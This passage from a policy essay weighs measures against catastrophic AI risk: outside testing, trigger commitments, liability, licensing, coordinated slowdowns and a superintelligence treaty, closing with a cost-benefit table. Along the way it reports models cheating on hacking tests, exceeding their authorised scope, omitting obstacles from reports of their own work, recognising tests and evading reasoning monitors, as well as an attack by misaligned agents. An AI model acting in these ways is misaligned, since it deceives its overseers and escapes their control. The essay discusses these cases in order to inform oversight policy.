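Narayanan and Kapoor build most of their policy from measures like these. They call this approach resilience: preparing society now to limit harm and recover from it, without predicting what form it will take. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend funding research on risks, requiring transparency, protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers, and helping defenders use AI, so that software maintainers can find flaws before attackers do. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, keeping powerful models in a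 few hands through licences and limits on publishing weights. They expect such limits to fail eventually, and until then to leave everybody dependent on a few companies.

Resilience helps with disasters that people can survive and recover from. It helps much less with a permanent loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely. Someone more worried than they are can support everything on their list and still think it insufficient.

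### Independent testing

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But in AISI's scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results may be right, since the scenarios differed, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's results would not have known about the malicious code.

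Outside testing takes staff time, may cause a few weeks of delay, and carries some risk of leaking trade secrets. It is useful even if the risk of catastrophe is small, because testers also find ordinary faults. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use outside testers, but it doesn't require them to use any.

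In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to going further by giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei wants governments to require this of every leading company, and compares it to bank regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

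The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks the comparison fails. He argues in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish criticism, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a launch, and Anthropic redacted part of METR's last report. Embedded evaluators would still see far more than outsiders do now, and a law could give them power later, once they know what to look for.

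### Commitments with a trigger

A company can promise in advance to add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability. People who disagree about when that will happen can still support the promise, and someone who thinks it will never happen gives up almost nothing by supporting it.

OpenAI's commitment was tested in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks,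 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

As that title suggests, a company that makes such a promise can also rewrite it. It may tighten the rules, but under commercial pressure it could loosen them just when they begin to hurt its business. SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish their safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company valued at $1.4 trillion. The EU's fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion.

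### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It had also become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

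The delay was justified only if somebody learned something or became safer in the meantime. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, so GPT-6.2 Astra is a reasonable guide to what the extra time achieved. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it came out on 17 November. That was 50 days after the announcement, and between two and a half and seven weeks after customers would have got GPT-6.1.

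OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks. So OpenAI may have repaired the problem with scope. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work, which looks a lot like the reporting problem that helped stop GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Some of the apparent repair could therefore be due to the model recognising tests or evading monitors. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing all three models' results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, and by letting AISI run its scenarios on GPT-6.1.

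The delay partly protected customers, who couldn't give a more deceptive model access to their files and accounts. But GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and AISI published its worrying results about that model on the same day. Holding back a release also doesn't protect anyone from a model inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI wasn't pausing the whole model family either, as it published a safety report on the related GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

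The decision therefore did very little to protect against an existential catastrophe. It is more valuable as a precedent, because a company preparing to sell shares let poor alignment results stop a launch. No law set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson praises the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one to make it, since its competitors might choose differently.

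### Liability and licensing

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its models cause. If the risk proves small, the company will pay for little beyond insurance and legal fees. Liability can compensate a hacked business, but no company could pay for a million deaths, and after extinction no one would be left to bring a claim.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. If the accident revealed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the company would owe an extra $1 billion. But a court would have to estimate that chance, and experts can't agree on such estimates. Companies also tend to oppose heavier liability. The European Commission proposed an AI liability law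 in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

Under a licensing system, a company would need official approval before releasing a very powerful model, or even before training one. This could stop a company that wrongly believes its model is safe. Jackson wants governments to have that power. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing. Regulatory capture is a serious worry. If the risk proved small, the public would have waited longer for useful products and had fewer companies to buy them from. A legislature could repeal the system, though companies with licences might lobby to keep it.

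The United States has already tried something similar without a law. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. A request like this is quick, but under a law with published criteria, companies would know what they have to prove and courts could check whether officials were fair.

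### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone may just fall behind. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). By mid-September the two companies' positions were much closer. Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears*), and Amodei had published his essay.

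Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it for alignment.

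This is an argument from option value. If a year of slower progress produced no better ways of aligning models, the delay would have failed by Amodei's own standard.

Besides embedded evaluators, his plan calls for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September plan. Karpf agrees that commercial races are dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning this one, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

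If the risk proves small, the main harm from slowing down is that cures arrive later. Amodei knows what such a delay can mean, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. Companies can speed up again after a slowdown, but that won't help the people who died during it.

American competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements alone don't prove an agreement, but if there was one, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers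 protected public safety.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for its November article *AI & Antitrust* also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits themselves, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with competitors.

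According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also proposed shared limits. Developers would show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or how a company would pass the check, and whether it slows anyone down will depend on those details.

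So far, countries have only made promises to each other. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

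Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. These initiatives cost little and could help governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but none of them yet limits what a company may build.

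### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops the race everywhere. In their book, they propose that countries gather advanced AI chips in places that international inspectors can monitor. Without monitoring, nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024, about as many as a single server holds. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how little computing power a superintelligence would need. The treaty would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, since these would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored warnings, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it, with air strikes if necessary.

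Inspectors could probably keep track of new chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, but suppressing ideas would be much harder. The treaty is meant to make war unnecessary, but it could start one if a nuclear-armed country refused to comply. Still, if alignment and oversight are as hopeless as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, all the less drastic measures will fail, and only something like this treaty could work.

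Many people want a ban without endorsing those details. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Most AI companies want to keep building, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does not need such drastic treatment.

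A conditional halt might attract more support. Governments would agree now to stop certain work if a particular warning sign appeared, such as an AI system running a company's research without human involvement. A sceptic who gave this a 5% chance of happening in the next decade would give the halt's drawbacks only a twentieth of their full weight. The agreement would need a clear rule for borderline measurements, and inspectors already in place. Political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so a government that starts drafting the rules when the warning sign appears will probably be too late.

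### Agreement between optimists and pessimists

A rough calculation shows how much precaution people with very different estimates of the risk could agree on. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for removing a 1% risk of death comes to about $34 trillion for the whole US population. The table lists three measures with invented costs and the share of the risk each would have to remove to justify its cost. The columns roughly match the estimates of LeCun, the 2022 superforecasters, Hubinger and MIRI.

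| Measure and assumed cost to the United States | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 0.4% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of reporting and outside testing, $10 billion | 3% | 0.07% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| A one-year slowdown, $300 billion | 88% | 2% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| A twenty-year ban, $60 trillion | Never worth it | Never worth it | 18% | 2% |

Even LeCun, who considers the risk tiny, should accept reporting and testing if they would remove 3% of it. He should reject the slowdown unless it would remove nearly all of the risk. The ban is worth considering only for someone who puts the risk above about 2%.

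The slowdown is the most sensitive to the assumptions. If it also delayed cures that would have saved 300,000 Americans, its cost would rise to about $3.3 trillion. To justify that cost, it would have to remove about a quarter of the danger for someone who put the risk at 0.4%, but only 1% of the danger for someone who put it at 10%. The very small percentages in the first row are not evidence that a particular programme works.

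People also disagree about whether some measures help at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on publishing models would make society more fragile, so a higher estimate of the danger wouldn't necessarily persuade them to accept such limits. Incident reports and outside testing are much less likely to backfire. An optimist may want nothing beyond these measures, but a pessimist has an extra reason to want them soon, because a slowdown or a treaty would need inspectors who already know how to examine an AI company.
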